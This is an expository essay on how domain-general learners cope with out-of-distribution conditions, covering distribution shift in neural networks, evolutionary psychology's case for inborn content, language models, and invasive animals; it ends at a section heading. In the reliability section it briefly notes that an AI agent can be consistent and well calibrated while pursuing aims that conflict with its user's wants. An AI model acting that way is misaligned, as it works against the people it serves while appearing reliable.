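# How reliable domain-general learning systems are in conditions they were not trained for

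## What is a domain-general learning system, and when are conditions out of distribution?

A domain-general learning system acquires its behaviour through a procedure that works the same way on every kind of problem and starts with no built-in knowledge about any particular one. The idea comes from the study of the mind. The psychologist Jean Piaget explained much of what children learn by a few general learning processes, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no such process could explain how they learn to speak. Machine learning now provides artificial examples, as engineers train much the same kind of neural network to translate text, play board games or read medical scans. These systems often do very well in the conditions in which they were trained.

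Conditions change, however, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a species spreads to an island with unfamiliar predators. A system may then perform worse. It may also remain just as skilful but pursue something other than the intended goal, and this second kind of failure needs separate treatment.

### Domains and degrees of generality

A domain is a class of problems that share structure a solver can exploit, such as recognising faces or choosing food. Psychologists have also used the word in other ways. In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson counted at least five meanings in one characterisation that its authors thought uncontroversial, including the information a mechanism takes in, the mechanism itself and the resulting behaviour. They chose to define domains in terms of problems. Because they were writing about evolved minds, they included only adaptive problems,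 which are recurring conditions that affect how well organisms reproduce. The definition used here drops that restriction because it makes little sense for a machine. As Wheeler and Atkinson acknowledge, it is still difficult to say when two problems are alike enough to belong to the same domain. For example, reading chest X-rays and reading wrist X-rays may be one domain or two.

Task-specific content is knowledge, goals or procedures about a particular domain that a system has before it learns from experience. Examples include an inborn distaste for bitter food and the value of a queen that a programmer writes into a chess program. A domain-general learner has no such content. Evolutionary psychologists quoted by Wheeler and Atkinson have complained that this describes a system by "only what it lacks". The complaint is fair, because a system without task-specific content needs something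 else to serve the same function.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit its data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with addition on a clock face of five hours, numbered 0 to 4. A learner sees that 1 + 2 gives 3, that 1 + 4 gives 0 and that 3 + 4 gives 2. A table that stores these results fits them perfectly, and so does the rule of adding and going round the clock. They differ at 2 + 4, where the rule gives 1 and the table has no entry. Because both fit the three examples, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it ends up with. Every learner that generalises has such a bias, but the bias need not concern any particular subject. A preference for smooth curves over jagged ones applies to both house prices and blood pressure, whereas an inborn expectation that faces have two eyes is task-specific.

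Generality is a matter of degree. Wheeler and Atkinson rank an abacus, a pocket calculator and a desktop computer as increasingly general. They think the idea of a mechanism that could solve any problem makes no sense, but they accept the idea of one that works in many domains. Neural networks are highly general, but not completely, because somebody has to turn the problem into numbers and choose a measure of error. A network's design may also carry assumptions. For example, the convolutional networks common in image recognition treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which assumes something about pictures but not about any particular thing in them.

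### The learner and the trained system

The word "system" can refer to a learning procedure or to what the procedure produces, and the two differ greatly in content. Wheeler and Atkinson draw a related distinction between mechanisms and information. A general-purpose mechanism can work on very specific information, as in Shakey, an early robot that pushed blocks around a set of rooms. Shakey used general-purpose logic, but its designers had given it knowledge of its small world in advance.

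A neural network starts with almost no information about specific tasks and acquires it through training. The network computes an answer from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, measures the error in the answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. The procedure is the same for X-rays and chess positions, and contains nothing specific to either. After training on a large collection of text, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, geography, programming languages and human habits.

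We cannot predict how a trained network will behave on a new problem just from knowing that its learning procedure is general. The network learned from examples, and what it learned is useful in new conditions only as far as those examples and the learner's inductive bias happen to carry over. With large language models, it is often hard to say which conditions are new, because outsiders seldom know what text was used in training.

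Systems also differ in whether they keep learning after training. Most networks in use are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change. Animals learn throughout life, and some artificial systems also update their weights in use. Language models are an intermediate case, because their answers tend to follow the pattern of worked examples in the prompt even though no weight changes. Zhao interprets this ability, called in-context learning, as adaptation to the local task at the time of use. Continued learning can help a system recover from a mistake that a frozen one might repeat indefinitely, but it can also change the behaviour that passed the tests.

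### Kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the set of situations a system learned from and how often each occurred. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the conditions in which the system is used. Situations are out of distribution when they were rare or absent in the training distribution. Rare situations are included because one that made up one in ten thousand training examples will usually have had little influence on what the system learned.

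In covariate shift, how often different inputs occur (P(X)) changes, but the probability of each answer given an input (P(Y | X)) stays the same. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) use the term diversity shift when new inputs come from a region that the training data never covered.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of new surroundings with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They used twenty sites in the American Southwest to keep the species the same while the scenery changed. Their classifier got 19% of uncropped animal pictures wrong at sites in its training data and 41% at other sites. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so a change in the mix probably does not explain the higher error rate. But each site had its own mix, and a network could have learned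 to use the scenery as a clue to the animal. Some of the increase may therefore come from changed correlations between scenery and species, not from the new scenery itself.

A spurious feature is one that predicted the right answer in training but has no stable connection with it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a correlation as spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that had learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models relied on factors such as the source of the data rather than on disease in the lungs. In correlation shift, features like these still occur, but they no longer go with the same answers. *OoD-Bench* (2021) formally defines diversity shift as a difference in which values of the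 underlying features occur at all, and correlation shift as a difference in how probable the values are where both sets of data contain them.

The rule itself may also change, which Zhao calls concept shift. For example, if a tax authority lowers a threshold, a return that was correct last year may be wrong this year even though every figure on it is the same. Even a system that mastered the old rule needs information about the change, either in its input or through further learning. A frozen system that doesn't get this information in its input will keep applying the old rule. Zhao also warns that people use all these labels without checking whether the part they assume is stable has stayed the same.

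### Cows and camels

The standard illustration of a spurious feature is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues about a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Later papers, including *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, describe it as an experiment by Beery and colleagues, who trained no such classifier. Beery and colleagues showed that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but that its top five labels for a picture of cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

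In an invented example, a learner trains on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand; of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. Classifying by background alone is correct for 950 photographs, or 95%. Classifying by the animal's shape is correct for only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden, but this accuracy is the same on either background.

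| Conditions of use (invented numbers) | Animals on their usual background | Right answers by background | Right answers by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds evenly mixed | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 5% | 90% |

A learner that minimises its training error will follow the background when the two clues disagree, even if it weighs both perfectly. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the pictures, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so when the clues disagree, the background is right about twice as often. Because the background is the best guide available for these pictures and this measure of error, the later failure does not come from careless learning.

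An ordinary test would not expose the problem. Engineers often shuffle their data and set part of it aside at random, so 95% of the cows in the test pictures are on grass too. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys needed information about how the data vary. If the pictures were sorted by country, with 80% of the cows on grass in one country and 90% in another, engineers could see from the variation that the background is an unstable clue.

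The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on how one describes the input. The swap doesn't change the rule for a person who looks at the whole picture, since a cow on sand is still a cow, but it reverses the rule for a classifier that uses only the background.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds, or fails safely, across the situations it meets, as distinct from its best or average performance. Success is usually measured as an average, and the cow classifier averages 95% on its training pictures. But it scores 100% on cows on grass and camels on sand, and 0% on cows on sand and camels on grass, so its success on its worst group is zero. The average is still high because the two failing groups make up only 50 of the 1,000 pictures. If a shift made those groups common, the classifier would often fail.

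Arjovsky and colleagues set a formal goal that judges a predictor f by its highest error over all the environments e it might meet, max R_e(f), where R_e(f) is its average error in environment e. Somebody has to decide which environments to include. Zhao points out that including environments with arbitrary answers makes the goal impossible to achieve, while too narrow a set may omit the shift that matters.

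A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the cow classifier reports 95% confidence in every answer. In training conditions it is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. After the swap it still reports 95% confidence but is right only 5% of the time, and a user who planned to double-check only the doubtful cases would check none.

How a system fails also matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapt standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using software tools. One of their measures is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks. Two agents that both succeed 90%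 of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks scores 1, since p is either 0 or 1 for every task. An agent that fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the task, scores 0.64. People can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they cannot predict when the second will fail. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision.

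Rabanser and colleagues also leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than this score. They measured this on two sets of test tasks, and other tasks might give different results. They also note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims that conflict with what its user wants, so a high score would not show that a system has the right goals.

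Task-specific content is one protection against misleading experience. Built-in knowledge that an animal stays the same animal when it walks onto sand would have given the cow classifier a reason not to rely on the background. Evolutionary psychologists argued that a mind without such content could not behave reliably at all. A domain-general learner needs other protection, and a suitable inductive bias can provide some. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of 40 datasets, trained models on the remainder and tested them on the missing regions. A model that adds up smooth curves lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a widely used method that combines decision trees. This was their only comparison, and it covered only new inputs under an unchanged rule. A bias towards smooth curves would not have helped the cow classifier. Wider training data might have helped it, as might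 further learning in use or a way to detect that the pictures had changed. How far can such measures keep behaviour reliable in new conditions without task-specific content?

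## Why did evolutionary psychologists argue that a content-free learner could not behave reliably?

The best-known case for task-specific content comes from evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made it in the late 1980s and the 1990s, arguing against what they called the Standard Social Science Model. In that model, people start life with a few general capacities, such as learning and imitation, and take nearly all their mental content from the society around them. Tooby and Cosmides held that a creature built this way could not have survived or raised children.

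### Plasticity and guidance

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that plasticity, the capacity to change behaviour in response to the environment, would be ruinous on its own, even though it gives an animal more ways to meet a problem. An animal could act in endlessly many ways, and most sequences of acts would kill it within hours, days or weeks. Only a tiny fraction would keep it alive, and fewer still would also lead to offspring. An animal that varied its behaviour freely, whatever its circumstances, would almost certainly fail to find these sequences.

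Evolutionary psychologists argued that people who praise flexibility confuse the capacity to vary with the capacity to vary appropriately. A lump of clay has the first capacity, since it can take many shapes. To vary appropriately, an animal needs a goal, such as finding food or getting home, a way to work out which response is likely to achieve that goal in its present circumstances, and the ability to carry out the response. Plasticity alone supplies only the last of these. An antelope with perfectly flexible legs will die of thirst if it doesn't have finding water as a goal or can't tell where the water is.

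Tooby and Cosmides conclude that natural selection can preserve plasticity only together with a guidance system, their term for the mechanisms that steer plasticity towards successful responses. They add that plasticity would be especially damaging inside the guidance system, whose methods have to stay fixed while the responses change.

This is hard to dispute, but it rules out little, because hardly anyone had claimed that animals act at random. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by reward and punishment, assumed that animals had a few drives, such as hunger. A rat that repeats whatever last brought it food has a goal and a crude way of choosing responses. The proportion of fatal sequences also matters less when someone protects the learner. Human infants are incompetent for years and survive because adults feed them and pull them away from fires. The argument shows that a learner needs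 guidance, but not yet that the guidance must contain anything about particular domains.

### Combinatorial explosion and the frame problem

Tooby and Cosmides argue that general guidance would be too weak, starting with how quickly the possible sequences of actions multiply. If a person can do only one of 100 things each minute, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sequences over two minutes, a million over three, and a trillion over six. Over an hour there are 100⁶⁰, or 1 followed by 120 zeros. No brain or computer could cope with this growth, called combinatorial explosion, by predicting the outcome of every sequence and comparing them.

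A learner cannot identify the right interpretation from observation alone, because any set of observations fits an unlimited number of interpretations. A child could interpret an unfamiliar word in endless ways, and infinitely many grammars could have produced any finite sample of sentences. Researchers in artificial intelligence had the same problem, since even programs that only moved a few blocks, such as Shakey's, needed a good deal of built-in knowledge.

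This kind of built-in structure is called a frame. It divides the world into kinds of things, sets a goal, suggests what to do and provides a test of success. In a spatial frame, footballers are solid objects that cannot pass through one another, while in a frame for coalitions they are members of two teams with opposed goals. Tooby and Cosmides use "the frame problem" to mean that systems fail to solve real problems when their frames are not rich enough. The term originally referred to a narrower problem in artificial intelligence, that of how a program can tell which facts an action leaves unchanged.

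A system that solves a narrow class of problems can have more built-in assumptions about them. A frog can find its prey with a simple bug detector in its retina because insects share features that most other objects lack. Tooby and Cosmides argue that as the class of problems widens, its members have less in common, so methods that suit only some of them start to give wrong answers and must be dropped. A perfectly general system could use only methods that work in every conceivable situation, and there are almost none (the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory are a related result). But this argument compares a system that has knowledge with one that lacks it. A system that starts without knowledge may acquire it, and can then apply different methods to different problems.

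The argument from combinatorial explosion has a similar gap, because it rules out exhaustive search but not every general way of learning. In a later paper, Cosmides and Tooby state that a domain-general system must evaluate every alternative it can define. Gradient descent is a counterexample. It has no content about any domain, yet it improves a network in small steps without evaluating every possible setting of the weights. It needs a measure of error, many examples and a problem on which small improvements add up. Its mistakes must also do little harm, which is true for a network in training but not for an animal beside a cliff.

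### Three reasons why general learning might fail

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, make the stronger claim that a human psychology with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved, even in principle. Our ancestors must have solved the problems of survival and reproduction, so any proposed design for the mind that could not have solved them is wrong. Cosmides and Tooby give three reasons for thinking that a purely general design fails this test. One is combinatorial explosion, and the other two concern what a learner could find out.

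A creature that learns by trial and error needs some definition of error, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single definition tracks fitness (success in passing on genes). Suppose a general learner somehow discovered that sex with relatives harms its fitness. If it generalised this to avoiding relatives altogether, it would stop helping them, which also harms its fitness. Different things count as mistakes when choosing a mate, sharing food or meeting a lion. They conclude that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible definitions of success.

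Their remaining reason is that nobody can observe some of the relevant relationships within one lifetime. They use the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule that selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper's reproduction and B is the benefit to the relative's. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through common descent, and is ½ for full siblings.

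Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping a full brother costs his sister 3 units (C) and benefits him by 4 (B). Under the rule, she should not help, because 3 is more than half of 4, but she cannot observe anything that would show her this. Her family's advice would also mislead her. Selection should have shaped her brother to press for help whenever ½C < B and their mother to encourage it whenever C < B, and both conditions hold here.

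Natural selection can pick up relationships that an individual could hardly learn from experience, because it in effect compares the results of different designs over millions of lives. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, give the example of plant toxins that an adult liver handles easily but that can harm an embryo. A pregnant woman eats thousands of compounds a day, and many early miscarriages go unnoticed, so she could hardly work out which food was to blame. On their account, nausea and food aversions in early pregnancy protect the embryo without her having to learn anything.

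These two reasons make a good case for built-in targets, and the second also supports some built-in knowledge. They give much weaker support to the claim that the learning itself must be specialised, because tasks with different definitions of success can share one learning mechanism. For example, if an animal found sweetness and warmth rewarding and pain punishing from birth, and all of these fed into one signal, it could use the same procedure to increase that signal whether it was looking for food or shelter. Only its sources of reward would be task-specific content.

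### Specialised machinery or specialised knowledge

Tooby and Cosmides took their arguments to support the hypothesis that the mind consists largely or entirely of specialised mechanisms, or modules. They put the number of modules in the hundreds or thousands, and others call this hypothesis massive modularity. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher Richard Samuels (1998) proposes an alternative, which he calls the Library Model of Cognition. In this model, people have inborn bodies of knowledge about particular domains, and general mechanisms use them, much as one reader can use books on many subjects. The model allows modules for perception and language but not for reasoning.

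Samuels points out that "domain-general mechanism" can mean either a mechanism that is not dedicated to one domain, or one that also has no inborn knowledge of any domain. All three reasons count only against the second kind. A general reasoner could have inborn standards of error for sex and for sharing food, and an inborn version of Hamilton's rule. It could also use inborn knowledge to narrow the options it considers. This is a strong objection to massive modularity, but it does not support the content-free learner, because the general reasoner's inborn knowledge is task-specific.

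Experiments have not settled which account is right. As evidence for a module for understanding other people's beliefs, some psychologists cite a difference between autistic people and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. In the studies Samuels describes, many autistic adolescents and adults with IQs in the normal range had difficulty predicting what a person with a false belief would do. People with Williams syndrome usually succeeded, despite average IQs in the 50s and 60s. Damage to a module could explain the difference, but so could damage to a store of knowledge. People with Williams syndrome also failed harder tasks of the same kind, and Samuels finds that either account can explain this too.

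The evidence from reasoning tasks is similarly open to doubt. In one task, volunteers saw cards showing R, J, 2 and 8 and chose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an R on one side has a 2 on the other. Only R and 8 can prove the rule false, and the philosopher David Buller reports in *Evolutionary Psychology* that on average 4% of people chose just those two. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, 73% chose the corresponding cards. Cosmides attributed such differences to an inborn module that detects cheats, though Buller sees no good evidence for it. Cosmides also found that 75% chose correctly when the rule was a made-up island custom, so familiarity with the rule cannot be the whole explanation. But a general reasoner that knew a lot about permission and cheating might do equally well, and we can't tell from an adult's answers whether that knowledge was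 inborn.

Buller also disputes the inference that problems with different solutions require different mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby had joked that a woman who chose a mate by her taste in food would choose a very strange mate. Buller replies that she could learn to make both choices through social learning, which means watching and copying others. A girl who copies her parents' choice of peaches learns to pick plump and juicy ones. When she later copies how other women choose partners, she learns different standards for partners. The same procedure produces different behaviour because it works on different examples. But copying works only if the people she copies already behave well, and the case of the sister and her brother shows how other people's interests can distort what they teach.

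Buller bases a more general alternative on brain development. Genes help to build a surplus of connections between brain cells, and competition driven mainly by sensory input then prunes them into specialised structures. He compares this to the immune system, where selection produced the process that makes antibodies, but the infections a person meets determine which antibodies it makes. On this view, plasticity is the main adaptation and much specialisation comes later. Buller still allows some inborn guidance. Infants prefer to look at three high-contrast blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth, but do not prefer real faces to the blobs. Even this slight bias is task-specific content, which suggests that a little guidance may have a large effect when the environment reliably supplies the rest.

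Shapiro and Epstein (1998), in *Evolutionary Theory Meets Cognitive Psychology*, objected that a general mechanism can do several jobs, just as one screwdriver can both drive and remove a screw. Tooby and Cosmides (1998) replied in *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences* that this leaves out whatever decides how to use the screwdriver, which must distinguish the two jobs. That is a fair point about guidance, but the ability to distinguish them need not be inborn, since apprentices learn it. The reply is also more moderate than massive modularity might suggest, because Tooby and Cosmides deny that everything in the mind will prove to be domain-specific and mention fairly general mechanisms for judging frequencies that they had proposed themselves.

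### Could evolution have found a modular mind?

Some defenders of modularity argue that only a mind of simple, separate modules could work fast enough. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues examine how hard it would be for evolution to find such a mind. A problem is tractable if some method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². For n = 50, n² is 2,500 steps, while a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about a million billion.

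Rich and colleagues describe evolution as a search for a mind whose average score across a set of situations reaches some minimum. The animal perceives each situation as a string of n binary digits, and its score, between 0 and 1, measures how well its actions suit that situation. In a massively modular mind, each module reads only a few of the n digits. The number of modules must also stay well below the number of situations, so that the mind cannot store a separate answer for each.

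Rich and colleagues prove that this search for a modular mind is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof shows how to quickly convert any case of a puzzle already known to be NP-hard into a case of the search. The puzzle is to choose from a collection of three-item sets so that every item appears exactly once. A fast general method for evolving modular minds would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Rich and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to evolution, since random variation and selection are also a form of computation.

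A classically rational mind considers all its options and picks the one with the highest expected value. Evolution could find such a mind easily, because a short program describes the whole procedure, but running that program would take far too long. Modularity instead shifts the hard work from thinking to evolution. The classically rational mind also doesn't show that a content-free learner could work, because something still has to tell it which outcomes are valuable.

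The proof rules out a method that works quickly in every case, which leaves open the possibility that specialised minds evolved. Evolution had to succeed only in the world as it was, and Rich and colleagues suggest that this world may have been "friendly" to both evolution and thought. The proof also concerns encapsulated modules, which use only a small part of the available information. Ermer and colleagues reject encapsulation as a requirement and use "module" for any mechanism organised to perform a particular function, so the proof does not cover their modules. But Rich and colleagues point out that giving up encapsulation also gives up the guarantee of fast thinking that made modules attractive. They suspect that evolution provided part of the solution and left minds able to configure their own strategies.

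### Success in new conditions as a side effect

A mind with many modules also has to turn on the right one for each situation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who accepted modules for perception and language but not for reasoning, raised this difficulty in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. In a review, Collins presents it as an attack on the idea of the mind as a Swiss army knife. Fodor argued that whatever assigns situations to modules must be more general than the modules themselves. Ermer and colleagues describe how simple cues might do this. In their example, the system that interprets behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires turns on when something moves by itself or responds to one's actions, because these cues reliably indicated an animal or a person in ancestral environments.

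That may answer Fodor about the past, but a robot vacuum cleaner also moves by itself and turns away when someone blocks its path. The cue is now a spurious feature, like the grass behind the cows, and a specialised system that relies on it will treat a machine as if it had desires.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that inborn mechanisms can be expected to perform well only where conditions resemble the ancestral ones in the relevant respects. Natural selection could adapt minds only to situations that kept recurring in the past, which for humans mostly means the life of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. People's ability to play chess and program computers cannot explain why their minds evolved as they did, just as a toaster's usefulness as a paperweight does not explain its design. Cosmides and Tooby therefore dismiss the argument that a general problem-solver would cope better with problems its ancestors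 never met.

An ancestral environment thus plays much the same role for an evolved mind as a training distribution does for a network. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a content-free learner would have failed in the conditions our ancestors repeatedly faced, but a mind full of inborn content would not necessarily do better once those conditions have gone. Inborn content helps in new conditions if it concerns something that has stayed the same, such as the solidity of objects, and can do harm if it concerns something that has changed.

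Their argument also assumes that our ancestors did not regularly face new conditions. If food sources and climates kept changing, an ability to deal with change could have been useful generation after generation, and selection could have favoured it without foresight. Some biologists explain general intelligence this way.

### Language models as a test

Grammar was the standard example of something a general learner could not acquire. In 1998 Tooby and Cosmides called domain-general connectionist models of syntax, neural networks that learn from sentences, "quite sharp failures". They had argued in 1992 that every technology must, as a matter of logic, have content-specific structure, and that a system's design had to supply the initial structure because the world could not.

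Current language models are also neural networks, and they write long passages of grammatical prose in many languages. Nobody programs the categories of noun and verb, or rules of agreement, into them. A model starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent to predict the next piece of a text. If a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer, so a model that tracks the subject will make smaller errors than one that uses only the last word. The network is designed for sequences whose parts may be related, but engineers use much the same design for images and proteins, so this is not built-in grammar.

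Combinatorial explosion does not stop these models either. A text of 20 pieces, each chosen from 50,000, can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. A model gives each possible next piece a probability, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text, so the model does not have to compare all the forms.

A learner without built-in grammar can therefore learn to write grammatical sentences from examples, and Tooby and Cosmides were wrong to call content-specific structure logically inevitable in every technology. But this does not show that children learn this way. Chomsky's argument concerned what children could learn from the speech around them, and large models train on trillions of words. A child who heard ten million words a year, a generous figure, would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at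 most 100 million words, and the better entries have learned many grammatical distinctions. These results weaken Chomsky's argument further, although many of these models trained on the same text repeatedly. The models also learn from sentences that people produced, so if human minds do have inborn grammatical structure, it has shaped the training data.

A language model also still needs a target. Prediction error measures only how well a model predicts text, so it isn't the single measure of success that Cosmides and Tooby thought impossible, even though it applies equally to recipes and legal contracts. A model trained only to predict text may continue a false medical claim as fluently as a true one. Developers therefore train models further on judgements of which answers are good, and what makes an answer good differs between medicine and poetry. People also choose the training text and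 discard designs that don't work. The network can begin without task-specific content because the people who train it provide much of its guidance and because it can survive billions of wrong predictions during training.

Evolutionary psychologists argued that a content-free learner could not discover relationships that nobody can observe in a lifetime. This argument is weaker for language models, because they learn from text, which records what many people have observed over centuries. A model can learn that some foods are dangerous in pregnancy, but whether it warns a pregnant user depends on what its training has taught it to do with that knowledge.

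## How do flexible animals fare in environments new to their lineage?

People have carried thousands of species to places where none of their ancestors lived. Such places are out of distribution for the whole lineage, because natural selection has not adapted the animals to them. Cosmides and Tooby expected inborn mechanisms to work well only where conditions resemble the ancestral ones, and many introduced animals do die out. But house sparrows now live on every continent except Antarctica. Flexible behaviour might explain some successes like this.

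### How past selection could prepare a lineage for something new

Natural selection has no foresight, but it can favour a trait that happens to be useful later if past and future environments have something in common. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated how this might happen in *How evolution learns to generalise*.

Their simulated organism is a network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity. It starts with an embryonic pattern of gene activity, which changes as the genes interact until it settles into an adult form. Both the embryonic pattern and the strengths of the interactions mutate. An organism is fitter the more closely its adult form matches a target, which represents the current environment and changes every so often. Richard Watson, one of the team, had already shown with other colleagues that gene interactions evolve under selection in a way mathematically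 equivalent to learning in a neural network.

The adult forms resemble insects with four parts, such as forewings and a tail. Each part has 16 possible configurations, but only two of them, roughly "present" and "absent", are ever fit. Kouvaris and colleagues used eight combinations of these as targets, ignoring the eight mirror images in which every part is reversed. The population evolved under only three of the eight targets. The researchers then held the gene interactions fixed, started development from random embryonic patterns, and recorded which adult forms resulted.

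| Conditions during evolution | Adult forms that development then tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target switches every 2 generations | One compromise form that matches none of the three targets |
| Every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| Every 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| Every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three others from the class |
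| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Mostly the three targets, with a larger share of the others |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours weaker interactions | Much the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours fewer interactions | All eight targets |

The last result probably depends on how the targets are built. In any three of the eight targets, some parts will occur together by chance. If hindwings always came with a tail, for example, a gene interaction linking the two would be spurious. It would improve the match to past targets but stop development from producing one part without the other. Links between parts are less likely to outweigh the penalty for having them than interactions within a part, which are useful in every environment.

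Without noise or costs, the match to the three past targets kept improving as evolution continued, but the match to the whole class improved at first and then got worse. This is overfitting, in which a learner fits the details of its examples at the expense of new cases. Noise delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A cost that was too high left the population with no useful structure. In a further test, Kouvaris and colleagues let the embryonic patterns evolve towards each of the eight targets, and populations with a history of noise or costs adapted faster than those without.

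This assumes that new environments only recombine parts that were fit before. If an environment required a third kind of wing, development that had specialised in the eight targets would be worse at producing it than unspecialised development, because specialised development no longer varies in that direction. The simulation also concerns the forms a lineage can produce. Each organism still gets one form, and selection has to remove the organisms that got the wrong one.

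### Brain size and innovation

An animal that can change its behaviour may still survive in a new place that does not suit its inherited form or habits. Biologists have often used brain size to test whether this flexibility helps, on the hypothesis that a larger brain relative to body size makes behaviour more flexible. The first support came from records of 645 introductions of 195 bird species. Species with relatively larger brains were more likely to establish themselves, after corrections for kinship between species, location and the effort people put into each introduction.

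Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, repeated the test with more than 400 introductions of 66 mammal species. They counted an introduction as a success if it led to a lasting population, and excluded introductions less than 20 years old. They compared each species' brain mass with the brain mass expected for its body mass within its order (rodents or carnivores, for example).

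Sol and colleagues found that relative but not absolute brain size predicted success. In their final model, which accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species used, each extra unit of relative brain size multiplied the odds of success by about 7 (e^1.94). This estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 25. A unit is also a large step on their logarithmic scale, equal to a brain at least 2.7 times as heavy as expected. Mammals succeeded in 343 of 446 attempts (77%), so even doubling the odds would raise the average chance of success only to 87%. The number of animals released was a stronger predictor than brain size. None of the other possible explanations they tested, such as fecundity, diet and mating system, removed the effect of brain size.

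A large brain could help for reasons unrelated to flexibility, so later researchers looked at behaviour directly. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, used a database of more than 3,800 published sightings of birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. Across 247 species and 12,269 introduction records, species with more of these innovations established themselves more often. The number of birds released was the only stronger predictor of success. New techniques predicted success somewhat better than new foods did.

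This supports the idea that flexibility helps, but it complicates the evidence from brains. Wang and Liu cite the earlier work on birds as showing that brain size acts mainly through flexible behaviour. That work used path analysis, which splits a correlation into direct and indirect routes, and found that the indirect route ran from large brains through innovation to success. Yet among the 144 species in their own study with brain data, Wang and Liu found almost no correlation between innovation and brain size (r = −0.05). The two results are hard to reconcile unless the choice of species or the way of counting innovations explains the difference. Innovation counts based on sightings depend on how many people watch a bird, and a species that has settled in many countries has more observers. If an analysis doesn't correct for this, success could be raising the innovation count as well as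 innovation leading to success.

Laboratory tests suggest that "flexibility" covers several abilities. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* describes tests on 203 perching birds from 15 species. Species that were better at reaching hidden food had larger brains and more recorded technical innovations. But neither measure was related to self-control or to reversal learning, in which a bird must change its choice when the rewarded and unrewarded cues are switched. In *Tracking Changing Environments*, Griffin, Guez and colleagues (2013) tested the Indian myna, a bird that has invaded many parts of the world. The mynas that solved a food puzzle fastest were also quick to learn which cue predicted food, but they were slower than the others to adjust when the cues changed meaning. An animal that is good at finding new solutions can therefore be poor at giving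 up old ones, and a new environment may require it to do both.

It is also unclear how new these environments are to a large-brained bird. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared over 1,200 species and found relatively larger brains in birds whose home ranges have more variable conditions over time. If variable conditions favoured large brains, these lineages evolved with change, even if the particular change they now face is new to them. Flexibility isn't the only way to cope with variable conditions, though. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* reports that some birds that live all year in harsh and changeable places, such as grouse, have small brains. Grouse can get through a winter on buds and conifer needles, which are poor food but nearly always available.

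### Does plasticity cause invasions?

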